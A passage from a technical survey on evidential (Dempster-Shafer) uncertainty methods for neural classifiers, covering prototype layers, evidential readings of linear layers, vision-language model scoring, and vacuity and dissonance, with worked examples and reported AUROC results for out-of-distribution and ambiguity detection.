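| d² to the cat prototype | d² to the dog prototype | κ | Cat | Dog | Θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.462 | 0.462 | 0.076 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.0001 | 0.860 | 0.00002 | 0.140 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.482 |
| 9 | 9 | 0.00000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.9998 |

An input close to both prototypes gets nearly the same masses as the conflict case, while an input far from both gets almost all its mass on Θ.

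The conflict does not always raise κ. Suppose training places a single prototype where cats and dogs overlap and gives it half membership in each class. An input at d² = 0.1 from it gets mass 0.43 on cat, 0.43 on dog and 0.14 on Θ, and κ is 0 because there is only one source. Daniel's internal conflict, 1 minus the largest plausibility of any single answer, is 0.43 here, which reflects the ambiguity.

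Ignorance also depends on the number of prototypes, because each one adds evidence. One cat prototype at d² = 4 leaves 0.98 on Θ, but fifty at that distance leave only 0.42. Neighbouring prototypes summarise much of the same training data, so combining them again counts evidence more than once. Ignorance depends on γ too, since lowering γ from 1 to 0.1 raises a prototype's support at d² = 9 from 0.0001 to 0.39. Training chooses γ to separate the known classes, with no data on how fast support should fade in empty regions.

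### The prototype layer on a deep network

Distances between raw photographs mean little, since moving an animal a few pixels changes most of the pixel values. Tong and colleagues therefore attached the prototype layer to the feature-extracting part of three existing image networks and trained the features and prototypes together. A final layer assigns each input to one class, a group of classes or the whole frame, depending on how much imprecision the user tolerates.

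The change hardly affected ordinary accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the evidential versions scored 89.8%, 93.6% and 99.1%, compared with 89.6%, 93.5% and 99.2% for the same networks with a standard output layer.

To test novelty detection, Tong and colleagues gave the CIFAR-10 networks unfamiliar images from CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in 100 classes, and from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They left out images whose classes also appear in CIFAR-10 and counted an input as rejected if the network assigned it to the whole frame. When the tolerance for imprecision, which ranges from 0.5 to 1, was between 0.7 and 0.9, the evidential networks rejected unfamiliar images and only a few familiar ones. The standard networks could not do this with the same kind of decision rule. Below 0.7 no network did well, and at 1 the evidential networks assign every input to the whole frame. The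 evidential networks also did better in tests on city sounds, with spoken digits as the unfamiliar input, and on relations between words in sentences.

These tests show that the prototype layer detects some unfamiliar inputs that a standard output layer misses, but not that it can tell unfamiliar inputs from ambiguous ones, because Tong and colleagues set out to reject "outliers together with ambiguous samples". *Evidential deep neural network in the framework of Dempster-Shafer theory* (Tong, 2022) also describes the approach as assigning both ambiguous patterns and outliers to sets of several classes. Two rejected inputs may have quite different masses, one with little evidence and the other with strong evidence for several classes, but the rejection rate counts both inputs the same way.

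### Giving the empty set and the whole set different jobs

Xie (2022), in *Dealing with confusing samples in image classification based model*, objects to using the whole frame to represent both "total ignorance", where an input resembles no known class, and "total imprecision", where it resembles all of them. Xie assigns ignorance to the empty set and imprecision to the whole frame.

Xie's method works on a network's raw outputs, one number per class before conversion to probabilities. For each class, it records the range of all the outputs over that class's training examples and fits a bell-shaped curve to each range. The curve is close to 1 for typical values and falls towards 0 outside them. A new input's "possibility" for a class is the average height of that class's curves at the input's outputs. Xie sorts the possibilities from largest to smallest, π₁ to π_K for K classes, and sets

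m(∅) = 1 − π₁,
m(the top j classes) = π_j − π_(j+1),
m(Θ) = π_K.

Suppose the possibilities are 0.9 for cat, 0.8 for dog and 0.1 for fox. The masses are then 0.1 on the empty set, 0.1 on cat, 0.7 on "cat or dog" and 0.1 on Θ. For a lawnmower with possibilities of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the empty set gets a mass of 0.9. Xie's method does not combine sources, so contradiction between sources cannot add to the empty-set mass as it does under Smets's rule. In Xie's method, a large mass on Θ means that the input resembles every class, whereas in the prototype classifier it means that there is little evidence.

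The two roles overlap in Xie's example, which uses five points from an artificial dataset with four classes. The point that the method assigns to all four classes has a mass of 0.56 on Θ and 0.37 on the empty set. When Xie converts the masses to probabilities, with "unfamiliar" as an extra class, "unfamiliar" gets 0.37 and no known class gets more than 0.18. The point is therefore ambiguous among all four classes under one decision rule and unfamiliar under the other.

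On real images, Xie compared the method with the energy score, another way to detect unfamiliar inputs from a network's raw outputs. Across six sets of unfamiliar images, Xie's method had an average AUROC of 0.963 for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with 0.922 for the energy score. For a CIFAR-100 network, the averages were 0.949 and 0.796. Xie's method did worse only on LSUN-Crop, a set of cropped scene photographs, where it scored 0.898 against 0.983 for the CIFAR-10 network and 0.827 against 0.936 for the CIFAR-100 network. When Xie gave the energy score extra unfamiliar images for training, which Xie's method does not need, the energy score moved ahead on CIFAR-10 (0.989 to 0.963) but not on CIFAR-100. None of these tests included ambiguous images, so they support using the empty set for unfamiliar inputs but don't show that the method separates unfamiliarity from imprecision.

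### When a new input lands near an old prototype

Every distance-based method relies on unfamiliar inputs having unfamiliar features, which training does not guarantee. A network trained to separate cats, dogs and foxes only needs features that distinguish these three, so it can discard whatever distinguishes a wolf from a dog. If the wolf's features land at d² = 0.1 from a dog prototype, the classifier gives dog 0.86 and Θ 0.14, exactly as it would for a dog at that distance. If they land near both a dog prototype and a fox prototype, κ is high, as it would be for an ambiguous photograph.

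The training loss may make this worse. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the true class and a rival each have mass 0.4, and Θ has 0.2. The loss is higher than if the two classes had 0.5 each, so training discourages mass on Θ. This is sensible for training inputs, which are all familiar. But the network can reduce the loss by moving features closer to the prototypes, and the loss doesn't keep the features of unseen classes away from them.

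Tong and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Their networks rejected more MNIST digits than CIFAR-100 photographs, which the researchers attribute to how little the digits resemble anything in CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100's objects are closer to the known classes. They are also a more realistic test, since a camera is more likely to photograph an unknown animal, such as a wolf, than a handwritten digit.

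Xie tried to improve the features with an extra loss term that pulls each class's training examples together and pushes the classes apart. On the artificial dataset, the classes became visibly more compact. On the image tests, the average AUROC stayed at 0.963 for CIFAR-10 and rose only from 0.949 to 0.950 for CIFAR-100. Compact classes leave more empty space between them, but an unknown class won't necessarily fall in that space.

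### A linear layer as evidence for and against each class

Most networks have no prototypes. Their last layer multiplies each feature by a coefficient for each class, adds up the results and converts the totals to probabilities. Denœux (2018), in *Logistic Regression, Neural Networks and Dempster-Shafer Theory*, proved that this calculation is equivalent to combining evidence by Dempster's rule.

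With two classes, cat and dog, feature j has the value φ_j and provides a weight of evidence

w_j = b_j × φ_j + a_j.

If w_j is positive, the feature supports cat with that weight, and if it is negative, it supports dog with the weight −w_j. Weights for the same class add under Dempster's rule, so all the evidence reduces to two totals, w⁺ for cat and w⁻ for dog. They give

κ = (1 − exp(−w⁺)) × (1 − exp(−w⁻)),
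m(Θ) = exp(−w⁺ − w⁻) / (1 − κ),
probability of cat = 1 / (1 + exp(w⁻ − w⁺)).

The last line is the standard logistic formula, which Denœux obtains by rescaling the plausibilities of cat and dog to sum to 1. The network's probability depends only on the difference between the two totals, so it is 0.5 whenever they are equal. If both totals are 2.30, we get the conflict case again, with κ = 0.81 and a mass of 0.053 on Θ. If both are 0.105, κ is 0.01 and the mass on Θ is 0.82.

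Denœux illustrated this with data on 462 South African men aged 15 to 64, of whom 160 had had a heart attack. The classifier used age and LDL cholesterol. An age above about 50 counts as evidence for a heart attack and a lower age as evidence against one, and the cut-off for cholesterol is about 6.87. A young man with high cholesterol has conflicting evidence, whereas a man near both cut-offs has almost no evidence either way.

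With more than two classes, a feature can support class k or its complement, "anything but k", depending on the sign of its weight for k. Each class then has a total for it, w⁺_k, and a total against it, w⁻_k. The rescaled plausibilities are proportional to exp(w⁺_k − w⁻_k), which is the usual softmax formula. The mass on the whole frame is

m(Θ) = exp(−sum of all w⁻_k) / T,

where T makes all the masses sum to 1 and grows with the evidence in favour of any class. Evidence for a class and evidence against one therefore both reduce ignorance.

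The complement sets also let the layer put mass on groups of classes. Denœux trained a small network on 900 simulated points from three overlapping classes. The mass went to single classes where one class dominated and to pairs or triples where classes overlapped. An ambiguous input can appear as mass on "cat or dog" instead of as κ, because features that don't distinguish the two classes give evidence for neither.

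### What the trained coefficients leave open

The network's predictions do not determine its conflict or its ignorance. The probabilities depend on the constants a_j only through their sum, so training determines only that sum. Suppose two features have weights of +1 and −1, which give κ = 0.40 and a mass of 0.23 on Θ. Adding 5 to the first feature's constant and subtracting 5 from the second's changes the weights to +6 and −6, which give κ = 0.995 and a mass of 0.001 on Θ. The probability is still 0.5, and the probabilities for all other inputs are also unchanged.

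Denœux makes this choice using the least commitment principle, which selects the weakest evidence that explains the outputs. He applies it by minimising the sum of the squared weights of evidence over the training data. The solution subtracts the training average from each feature and, with several classes, the average across classes from each coefficient. Denœux notes that weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large coefficients, serves roughly the same purpose.

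The principle removes the arbitrary constants but not the dependence on how the network arranges its features. Suppose that, for one photograph, one feature supports cat with weight 2.30 and another supports dog with weight 2.30, so κ = 0.81. A second network could replace both with a single feature equal to the sum of their signed weights. The two networks would give the same probability for every photograph, but for this one the single feature has a weight of 0, so κ is 0 and Θ gets all the mass. The same photograph can therefore look ambiguous with one network and uninformative with the other.

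Ignorance in this reading also differs from distance to the training data. It is high when the features are near their cut-offs, as they are for a man of 50 with average-to-high cholesterol, who is a familiar case. A man of 95 is far outside the age range of the heart data, yet his age would provide about three times as much evidence for a heart attack as the oldest man's in the data, because the weight of evidence keeps growing in a straight line. The weights from a linear layer increase with distance, whereas a prototype's support fades. Xie mapped network outputs for five image datasets and four network designs and found that points far from the training data also had high outputs, often for several classes at once.

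The linear reading therefore assigns ignorance to an unfamiliar input only if the input activates the features weakly. An input that activates them strongly in opposing directions produces conflict, and one that activates them strongly in a single direction produces a confident answer.

### Applying the reading to vision-language models

Huang and colleagues use Denœux's result to score large vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. Their method, Evidential Uncertainty Quantification (EUQ), needs no training and only one pass through the model. The model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, EUQ takes the features entering the last layer and computes weights of evidence for and against every possible output. With J outputs, the conflict score is

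CF = the sum over j of m⁺(j) × (1 − pl⁻(j)),

where

m⁺(j) = (exp(w⁺_j) − 1) / (sum of all exp(w⁺) − J + 1),
pl⁻(j) = exp(−w⁻_j) / (1 − product of all (1 − exp(−w⁻))).

Here m⁺(j) is the mass on output j after combining all the evidence in favour of outputs, and pl⁻(j) is its plausibility after combining all the evidence against them. The score is Denœux's κ between the two combined bodies of evidence. The ignorance score is

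IG = the sum over j of exp(−w⁻_j).

EUQ averages both scores over the tokens of the answer. On one model, the conflict score took about 0.001 seconds to compute and the ignorance score about 0.005 seconds, while generating the answer took 0.1 seconds. Methods that sample ten answers and compare them took about 0.9 seconds.

The conflict score follows Denœux's definition, but the ignorance score does not. Huang and colleagues describe ignorance as the mass on the whole frame Θ, and computing that mass requires combining the evidence for and against all the outputs. Their formula leaves out the evidence for each output. It takes the mass that the evidence against each output leaves on Θ and adds these masses up without combining them. If the evidence against each output fails to rule it out with probability exp(−w⁻), the sum is the expected number of outputs not ruled out. This is closer to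 nonspecificity, which depends on the size of the remaining set, than to the mass on Θ.

The next table compares the scores on the frame {cat, dog, fox}, where IG is at most 3. Each feature's weights sum to zero across the classes, as Denœux's solution requires.

| Weights from the features | CF | IG | m(Θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One: cat +2.3, dog −1.15, fox −1.15. Another: dog +2.3, cat −1.15, fox −1.15 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.002 |
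| One: cat +0.1, dog −0.05, fox −0.05. Another: dog +0.1, cat −0.05, fox −0.05 | 0.01 | 2.81 | 0.68 |
| One: cat +1.5, dog −0.75, fox −0.75 | 0 | 1.94 | 0.05 |
| One: cat +6, dog −6, fox 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 0.000006 |

EUQ separates strong opposed evidence from weak evidence, as the first two rows show. In the last two rows, IG ranks the inputs in the wrong order. It gives a higher ignorance score to the input with overwhelming evidence for cat than to the one with moderate evidence, because no evidence counts directly against fox. A language model has thousands of outputs, so this error has many more chances to occur.

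Another problem is that, for a one-token answer, both scores would depend on the input through only two numbers, the total of its positive features and the total of its negative ones. Denœux measures each feature from its average over the training data, whereas EUQ uses its average over the tokens of the answer. With a single token, each feature equals its own average, so the terms containing the feature's coefficient for each output cancel in the published solution. The weight from feature i to output j then becomes the feature's value times output j's average coefficient. Many of the tests asked for only "yes" or "no", so the scores there may mostly reflect how strongly the features respond.

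### Results on four models

Huang and colleagues tested four models on questions likely to cause hallucinations, attempts to elicit harmful content, images altered to fool the model, and OOD images. The table gives the AUROC for hallucinations and OOD images.

| Model | Hallucination, CF | Hallucination, IG | OOD, CF | OOD, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | 0.774 | 0.716 | 0.809 | 0.999 |
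| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.802 | 0.591 | 0.996 | 0.997 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 0.611 | 0.768 | 0.791 | 0.795 |
| MoF-Models-7B | 0.855 | 0.553 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| Mean | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.894 | 0.948 |

Their conclusion that hallucinations go with high conflict and OOD failures with high ignorance rests on these means. The AUROC here measures how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones within one type of data, not how well it separates familiar, ambiguous and OOD images.

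The difference on OOD data is also small. Conflict scored 0.894, well above the best competing method's 0.694, so a high conflict score doesn't mean an input is familiar. Ignorance led by 0.02 or less on three of the models, and nearly all of its average lead comes from DeepSeek.

On hallucinations, the ranking of conflict and ignorance reversed for InternVL and also depended on the type of question. When questions asked whether an object was in the picture, the four-model average was 0.886 for conflict and 0.810 for ignorance. When they asked about relations between objects, such as whether a man was wearing a black jacket, ignorance did at least as well as conflict on every model, averaging 0.671 against 0.571. The link between conflict and hallucination therefore holds more for invented objects than for hallucinations in general.

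The OOD images have another weakness as a test. Huang and colleagues made them from captions with an image generator, in three corrupted forms (blurred, noisy or pixelated) and three painting styles, so they show familiar subjects with a changed appearance and no new classes. Each question gave the model the picture's caption and asked whether it matched. According to their description, the caption was always the true one, so the right answer was always "yes". Separating wrong answers from right ones therefore meant separating "no" from "yes", and any score that ran higher for one of these words would have an AUROC near 1. Qwen was right on only 27% of these questions, so it usually answered "no". The altered-image test used the same design, asking whether the picture showed its true label.

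The pattern only partly held for a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Conflict still scored higher than ignorance on hallucinations (0.817 to 0.763), but it also scored higher on OOD images (0.731 to 0.714). Ignorance only matched the entropy of the model's token probabilities there, a standard uncertainty score.

In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on unfamiliar classes, Huang and colleagues trained one simple image classifier on handwritten digits and another on German traffic signs, then used pictures of clothing as OOD inputs. The ignorance score had an AUROC of 0.995 for both classifiers, while conflict had 0.972 and 0.944. On images altered to fool the classifiers, conflict did better, with 0.935 and 0.962 compared with 0.701 and 0.894 for ignorance. This is better evidence that the two scores respond to different things. However, clothing is a far OOD input for a digit classifier,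 and the experiment included no near OOD or naturally ambiguous inputs.

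## Networks trained to output evidence

Evidential deep learning trains a network to output evidence directly, whereas a prototype layer computes masses from distances and Denœux's linear reading extracts them from a trained classifier. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. For each input, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence for each class, and a short formula converts these amounts into a mass function. This takes one pass through one network, while the usual alternatives average over many passes or several networks.

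### From evidence counts to masses

An ordinary classifier needs only one change. Its last layer normally ends in the softmax function, which forces the outputs to be probabilities. Sensoy and colleagues replace it with a function that only prevents negative outputs. With K classes and evidence e₁ to e_K, they define

α_k = e_k + 1,
S = the sum of all α_k = total evidence + K,
b_k = e_k / S,
u = K / S.

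The numbers b₁ to b_K and u add up to 1 and form a mass function, where b_k is the mass on class k alone and u, called the vacuity, is the mass on the whole frame Θ. In one of Sensoy and colleagues' examples, a ten-class network has a belief of 0.8 in one class and a vacuity of 0.2. S is then 10 / 0.2 = 50, so the evidence for that class is 50 − 10 = 40 units. With a hundred classes, the same belief and vacuity would require 400 units.

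The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over the class probabilities. If every α is 1, the distribution is flat, so all combinations of class probabilities are equally plausible. If every α is 50, the distribution is concentrated around equal probabilities for all the classes, which represents high confidence that the classes are equally likely. The average probability of class k is its betting probability, α_k / S = b_k + u/K.

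The results of Dempster's rule for the two running cases can be converted into evidence. The conflict case gives 27 units for cat, 27 for dog and none for fox, while the ignorance case gives about a third of a unit each for cat and dog.

### Vacuity and dissonance

Vacuity measures ignorance. κ cannot serve as the matching conflict score, because a single network is a single source and κ compares two. Researchers use dissonance instead, which Audun Jøsang and colleagues defined in 2018 for subjective logic, Jøsang's version of belief functions. It compares the beliefs in every pair of classes:

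dissonance = the sum over k of b_k × (the sum over j ≠ k of b_j × Bal(j, k)) / (the sum over j ≠ k of b_j),

where Bal(j, k) = 1 − |b_j − b_k| / (b_j + b_k). The balance Bal is 1 when two classes have equal belief, and it counts as 0 when either has none. Each class therefore contributes its own belief, scaled by how evenly its rivals match it.

| Dirichlet parameters α | Average probabilities | Vacuity | Dissonance |
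|---|---|---|---|
| (50, 1, 1) | 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.06 | 0 |
| (50, 50, 50) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| (28, 28, 1), the conflict case | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| (1.34, 1.34, 1), the ignorance case | 0.36, 0.36, 0.27 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

For (50, 50, 50), each class has evidence 49 and belief 49/150 = 0.327. All the balances are 1, so the dissonance is 3 × 0.327 = 0.98. The first three rows come from Hu, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks*. They describe the triples as measures of evidence, but the scores are correct only if the triples are Dirichlet parameters. One unit of evidence for each class would give a vacuity of 0.5 and a dissonance of 0.5.

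The second and third rows have the same average probabilities, so any score computed from those averages is the same for both. Entropy, the most common such score, is at its maximum in each. Vacuity and dissonance separate the two rows completely.

Vacuity and dissonance cannot both be high. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Uncertainty Aware Semi-Supervised Learning on Graph Data* that the two add up to at most 1. This is because no balance exceeds 1, so dissonance cannot exceed the total belief, which is 1 minus the vacuity.

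Dissonance also differs from Daniel's internal conflict, which is 1 minus the largest plausibility of any single class. Internal conflict is 0.49 for an even split between two classes, α = (50, 50, 1), and 0.65 for an even split among three. Dissonance is 0.97 and 0.98 in the same two cases, so it hardly depends on how many classes the evidence is split between.

### What the training loss rewards

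Nobody can label a photograph with its correct amount of evidence, so the network has to learn evidence from class labels alone. Sensoy and colleagues use the squared error between the label and the class probabilities, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. For one training example it equals

the sum over k of (y_k − p_k)² + p_k(1 − p_k) / (S + 1),

where y_k is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and p_k = α_k / S. The first term penalises wrong average probabilities, and the second penalises a spread-out distribution. For a photograph labelled "cat" on the frame {cat, dog, fox}, the loss is 0.83 with no evidence, 0.064 with 9 units for cat and 0.001 with 99.

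This loss alone does little to prevent evidence for the wrong classes. Sensoy and colleagues describe a network that learns to treat a large circle as evidence for the digit 0. Some sixes contain the same circle, but if there are few of them, weakening this evidence raises the loss on the zeros more than it lowers the loss on the sixes. They therefore add a penalty on evidence for the wrong classes. It sets the labelled class's α to 1, which removes the evidence for the correct answer, and measures how far the resulting Dirichlet distribution is from the flat one using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. The weight of the penalty, λ, rises by 0.1 with each pass through the training data until it reaches 1, so that the network has time to learn difficult examples before the penalty pushes their evidence to zero.

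The penalty has a side effect on ambiguous inputs. Suppose the training data contain many photographs of one ambiguous kind, half labelled "cat" and half "dog". Evidence for dog is misplaced when the label is "cat", and evidence for cat is misplaced when the label is "dog". The next table gives the evidence that minimises the average loss for these photographs.

| Weight of the penalty λ | Best evidence for cat and dog, each | Vacuity | Dissonance |
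|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unlimited | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.14 |

With the penalty at full weight, the best output for a familiar but ambiguous photograph is almost no evidence, which puts its vacuity above the ignorance case's 0.81. A photograph that is always labelled "cat" incurs no penalty on its cat evidence, so its vacuity falls towards 0. Vacuity then separates easy photographs from difficult ones instead of familiar ones from unfamiliar ones. A real network shares its parameters across all inputs, so it will not reach these values exactly, but training pushes it in this direction. Sensoy and colleagues intended the total evidence to shrink to zero for any example the network cannot classify correctly.

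Later researchers noticed the problem. *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (2023) argues that the original method makes it harder for the network to learn evidence, especially for examples with high data uncertainty. In *Quantifying Classification Uncertainty using Regularized Evidential Neural Networks*, Zhao, Ou and colleagues (2019) point out that the penalty raises vacuity where the network is likely to make mistakes, such as at the boundaries between classes. The training does not necessarily raise vacuity far from the data, where unfamiliar inputs lie.

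Sensoy and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this. They trained a small image network on handwritten digits and tested it on pictures of letters, then trained another on five CIFAR-10 classes and tested it on the other five. On the known classes, accuracy was 99.3% for digits and 83% for CIFAR-10, compared with 99.4% and 76% for a standard network. On the unfamiliar images, the evidential network's predictions had higher entropy than those of every competing method, which is the desired result. A standard network also misread a rotated 1 as a 2 or a 5 with high confidence, while the evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply after about 50 degrees of rotation. However, Sensoy and colleagues scored the unfamiliar images by entropy, because the competing methods had no vacuity to compare. Entropy is as high for an ambiguous digit as for a letter, and the tests included no set of ambiguous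 inputs.

### Training with outliers

Training on examples of unfamiliar inputs might teach a network to report high vacuity on them when the labels alone do not. Zhao, Ou and colleagues added two terms to the loss, one that rewards high vacuity on outliers and another that rewards high dissonance on boundary examples. They trained on five CIFAR-10 classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat and deer), used ships and trucks as the training outliers, and tested on dogs, frogs and horses. To find boundary examples, they compared each training image with its ten most similar images and chose the 500 images whose neighbours' labels conflicted most.

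The vacuity term clearly improved the detection of dogs, frogs and horses. The dissonance term alone did not improve on the plain evidential network, but using both terms gave the best results. The similarity measure compared raw pixels, so the "boundary" images may often have been images with similar backgrounds. This could explain why the dissonance term alone didn't help.

Their artificial dataset shows that where vacuity is high depends heavily on the choice of training outliers. The data formed three clusters on a plane, and the outliers lay below them to the left and right. After training, vacuity was high across the whole region below the clusters but not above them or at the sides. The network had learned where the outliers were, but had not learned to treat every region away from the data as unfamiliar.

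Hu, Ou and colleagues tried to cover more directions by generating the outliers. They trained a second network to produce images that at first looked nothing like the training data and gradually came to resemble it. They trained the classifier to give all of these images high vacuity. The table shows some of the resulting AUROCs for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

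| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax | Plain evidential (entropy) | With generated outliers (entropy) | With generated outliers (vacuity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.889 | 0.786 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.952 | 0.529 | 0.993 | 1.000 |

Hu and colleagues found that the plain evidential network did worse than an ordinary softmax network in ten of the eleven pairings they tested. Before they introduced outliers, a network trained on CIFAR-10 gave arbitrary inputs a vacuity of about 0.2. Introducing outliers produced most of the improvement, while switching the score from entropy to vacuity added at most 0.009 in any pairing.

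Vacuity should have an advantage over entropy when familiar images are ambiguous, and Hu and colleagues' plots suggest that it does. On CIFAR-10, the familiar images that the outlier-trained network misclassified had very low vacuity and raised dissonance, whereas unfamiliar images had high vacuity. The boundary images had middling entropy. Hu and colleagues reported no AUROC for dissonance, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

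Text classifiers behave similarly. Hu and Khan (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reliable Text Classification*, trained classifiers on news articles, short questions and movie reviews, then tested each against five other kinds of text, such as image captions and restaurant reviews. They used Wikipedia sentences as training outliers. The table gives the average AUROC for classifiers built on BERT, a pre-trained language model.

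| Training text | Softmax | Plain evidential | Softmax with outliers | Evidential with the same outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.918 | 0.689 | 0.986 | 0.991 |
| Questions | 0.635 | 0.683 | 0.953 | 0.995 |
| Movie reviews | 0.756 | 0.690 | 0.867 | 0.878 |

Comparing the last two columns gives the fairest estimate of what evidence adds, because both classifiers used the same Wikipedia sentences. They differ by 0.005 on news, 0.042 on questions and 0.011 on movie reviews. With smaller recurrent networks, the plain evidential classifier beat softmax on news but was much worse on questions (0.569 against 0.814) and movie reviews (0.496 against 0.618).

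Wikipedia sentences helped least when the unfamiliar text was close to the training text. A classifier trained on one set of movie reviews and tested on another, IMDB, had an AUROC of 0.795. Hu and Khan raised this to 0.959 by creating artificial outliers, shifting the training examples' internal representations slightly away from the data. Using both kinds of outliers gave 0.977 on IMDB but only 0.772 on news text, where softmax with Wikipedia outliers had 0.812. It is also unclear whether the IMDB reviews should be flagged, since a sentiment classifier for movie reviews can reasonably classify them.

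### Using distance from the training data

Zhao, Chen and colleagues gave the network a target for its evidence instead of examples of outliers. They worked on graphs, such as networks of papers that cite one another, in which the classifier predicts each paper's topic from its text and links. Each labelled paper contributes evidence for its own topic to every other paper, and the contribution shrinks as the number of links separating them grows. Training pulls the network's Dirichlet parameters towards the estimate these contributions give. If one paper is at least as far as another from every labelled paper, its estimated vacuity is at least as high. The method resembles Denœux's prototypes, but it measures distance in links instead of between features.

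They removed one to four classes from each of six datasets, trained on the rest and tested whether the scores could be used to detect the removed classes. Three datasets are citation networks, one links physics co-authors, and two link Amazon products that customers buy together. The table gives the AUROCs. The full method also averages over random variations of the network and imitates a standard graph network, but the distance target accounted for the improvement on the one dataset for which they report each component's effect.

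| Dataset | Plain evidential, vacuity | Plain evidential, dissonance | Full method, vacuity | Full method, dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 0.845 | 0.810 | 0.876 | 0.755 |
| Citeseer | 0.784 | 0.594 | 0.848 | 0.552 |
| Pubmed | 0.715 | 0.682 | 0.746 | 0.679 |
| Amazon Photo | 0.634 | 0.781 | 0.934 | 0.764 |
| Amazon Computer | 0.532 | 0.701 | 0.823 | 0.766 |
| Coauthor Physics | 0.882 | 0.858 | 0.913 | 0.876 |
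| Mean | 0.732 | 0.738 | 0.857 | 0.732 |

With the plain network, vacuity was no better than dissonance on average at finding new classes, and it was much worse on both Amazon datasets. With the full method, vacuity did best on every dataset. On Amazon Photo, vacuity scored 0.640 when the method included everything except the distance target, and 0.934 once the target was added. Vacuity's link with unfamiliarity therefore came mainly from the distance information the researchers supplied.

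Dissonance was better than vacuity at finding mistakes on known classes. On the three citation networks, it had AUROCs of 0.824, 0.740 and 0.733 for ranking wrong predictions above right ones, compared with 0.706, 0.654 and 0.641 for vacuity. The standard score, the entropy of an ordinary graph network, had AUROCs of 0.796, 0.714 and 0.685, which are 0.026 to 0.048 lower than those for dissonance. These results are indirect evidence that dissonance detects ambiguity, because a classifier can also be wrong about a clear case.

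### Learning classes one group at a time

In continual learning, a network learns new classes in stages and tends to forget the earlier ones. Classes it has not yet learned are unfamiliar to it. Aguilar, Raducanu and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Evidential Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, split CIFAR-100 into steps of 10 or 20 classes and kept 20 images from each earlier class. After each step, they tested whether the scores separated the classes learned so far from those still to come.

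| Score | Steps of 10 classes | Steps of 20 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuity | 0.644 | 0.724 |
| Dissonance | 0.557 | 0.570 |
| Best competing method | 0.625 | 0.672 |

These AUROCs are far below those of Hu and colleagues. The unseen classes come from the same collection of photographs as the known ones, and the network was trained without outliers.

Forgetting also made vacuity less useful for telling old classes from unseen ones. As training went on, the vacuity of old classes rose towards that of unseen classes. The network lacks evidence for both a class it has forgotten and one it has never seen, even though it was trained on the first. Dissonance helped a little. It tended to be higher for old classes, whose evidence conflicted with that of newer classes, than for unseen ones. A weighted sum that treated high vacuity and low dissonance as signs of an unseen class separated old from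 unseen classes better than vacuity alone for some weights, such as 0.3 on vacuity and 0.7 on low dissonance.

### When ambiguous inputs resemble outliers

Training a network on outliers does not guarantee that its outputs will distinguish them from ambiguous inputs. *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples* (Nandy, Hsu and Lee, 2020) studies Dirichlet prior networks, which are closely related to evidential deep learning and are trained on both familiar examples and outliers. The training target for a familiar example is a Dirichlet distribution with a large α for the correct class and an α of 1 for each of the others. The target for an outlier is the flat distribution, with every α equal to 1.

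Nandy and colleagues show that when the labels disagree, the loss divides the large α among the classes. This makes the distribution flatter for an ambiguous example than for a clear one, and so closer to the target for outliers. The usual scores rise even when the total of the α values stays the same. For example, (0.01, 0.01, 101.98) and (34, 34, 34) both sum to 102, but the mutual information, which measures how much the class probabilities vary under the Dirichlet distribution, is 0.0008 for the first and 0.0097 for the second. With 100 classes instead of three, the values are 0.02 and 0.23. In Nandy and colleagues' experiments, the totals were also lower for familiar images that the network misclassified.

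Their remedy is to change the α values for outliers rather than for ambiguous examples, by training the network to give outliers values below 1, such as (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). A Dirichlet distribution with such values puts almost all its weight near the corners, where one class has nearly all the probability, without favouring any one corner. The mutual information is 0.84 for (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), compared with 0.1 for (3, 3, 3) and 0.03 for (10, 10, 10). The loss has a term that rewards larger raw outputs on familiar examples and smaller ones on outliers.

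For a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, an ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.688 and the earlier prior network had 0.838. Prior networks trained with the new loss had 0.922 when the α values for outliers were at least 1, and 0.945 when they were below 1. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the three prior networks had 0.978, 0.980 and 0.990, in the same order. Using α values below 1 for outliers, which is the actual remedy, added about 0.01 to 0.02.

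Nandy and colleagues also measured the gap between unfamiliar images and misclassified familiar ones, which is closer to the problem they set out to solve. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each group's scores and computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. The divergence rose from 1.8 to 44.5 on the CIFAR-100 task, but only from 1.4 to 2.1 on the ten-class CIFAR-10 task, where the two groups remained close.

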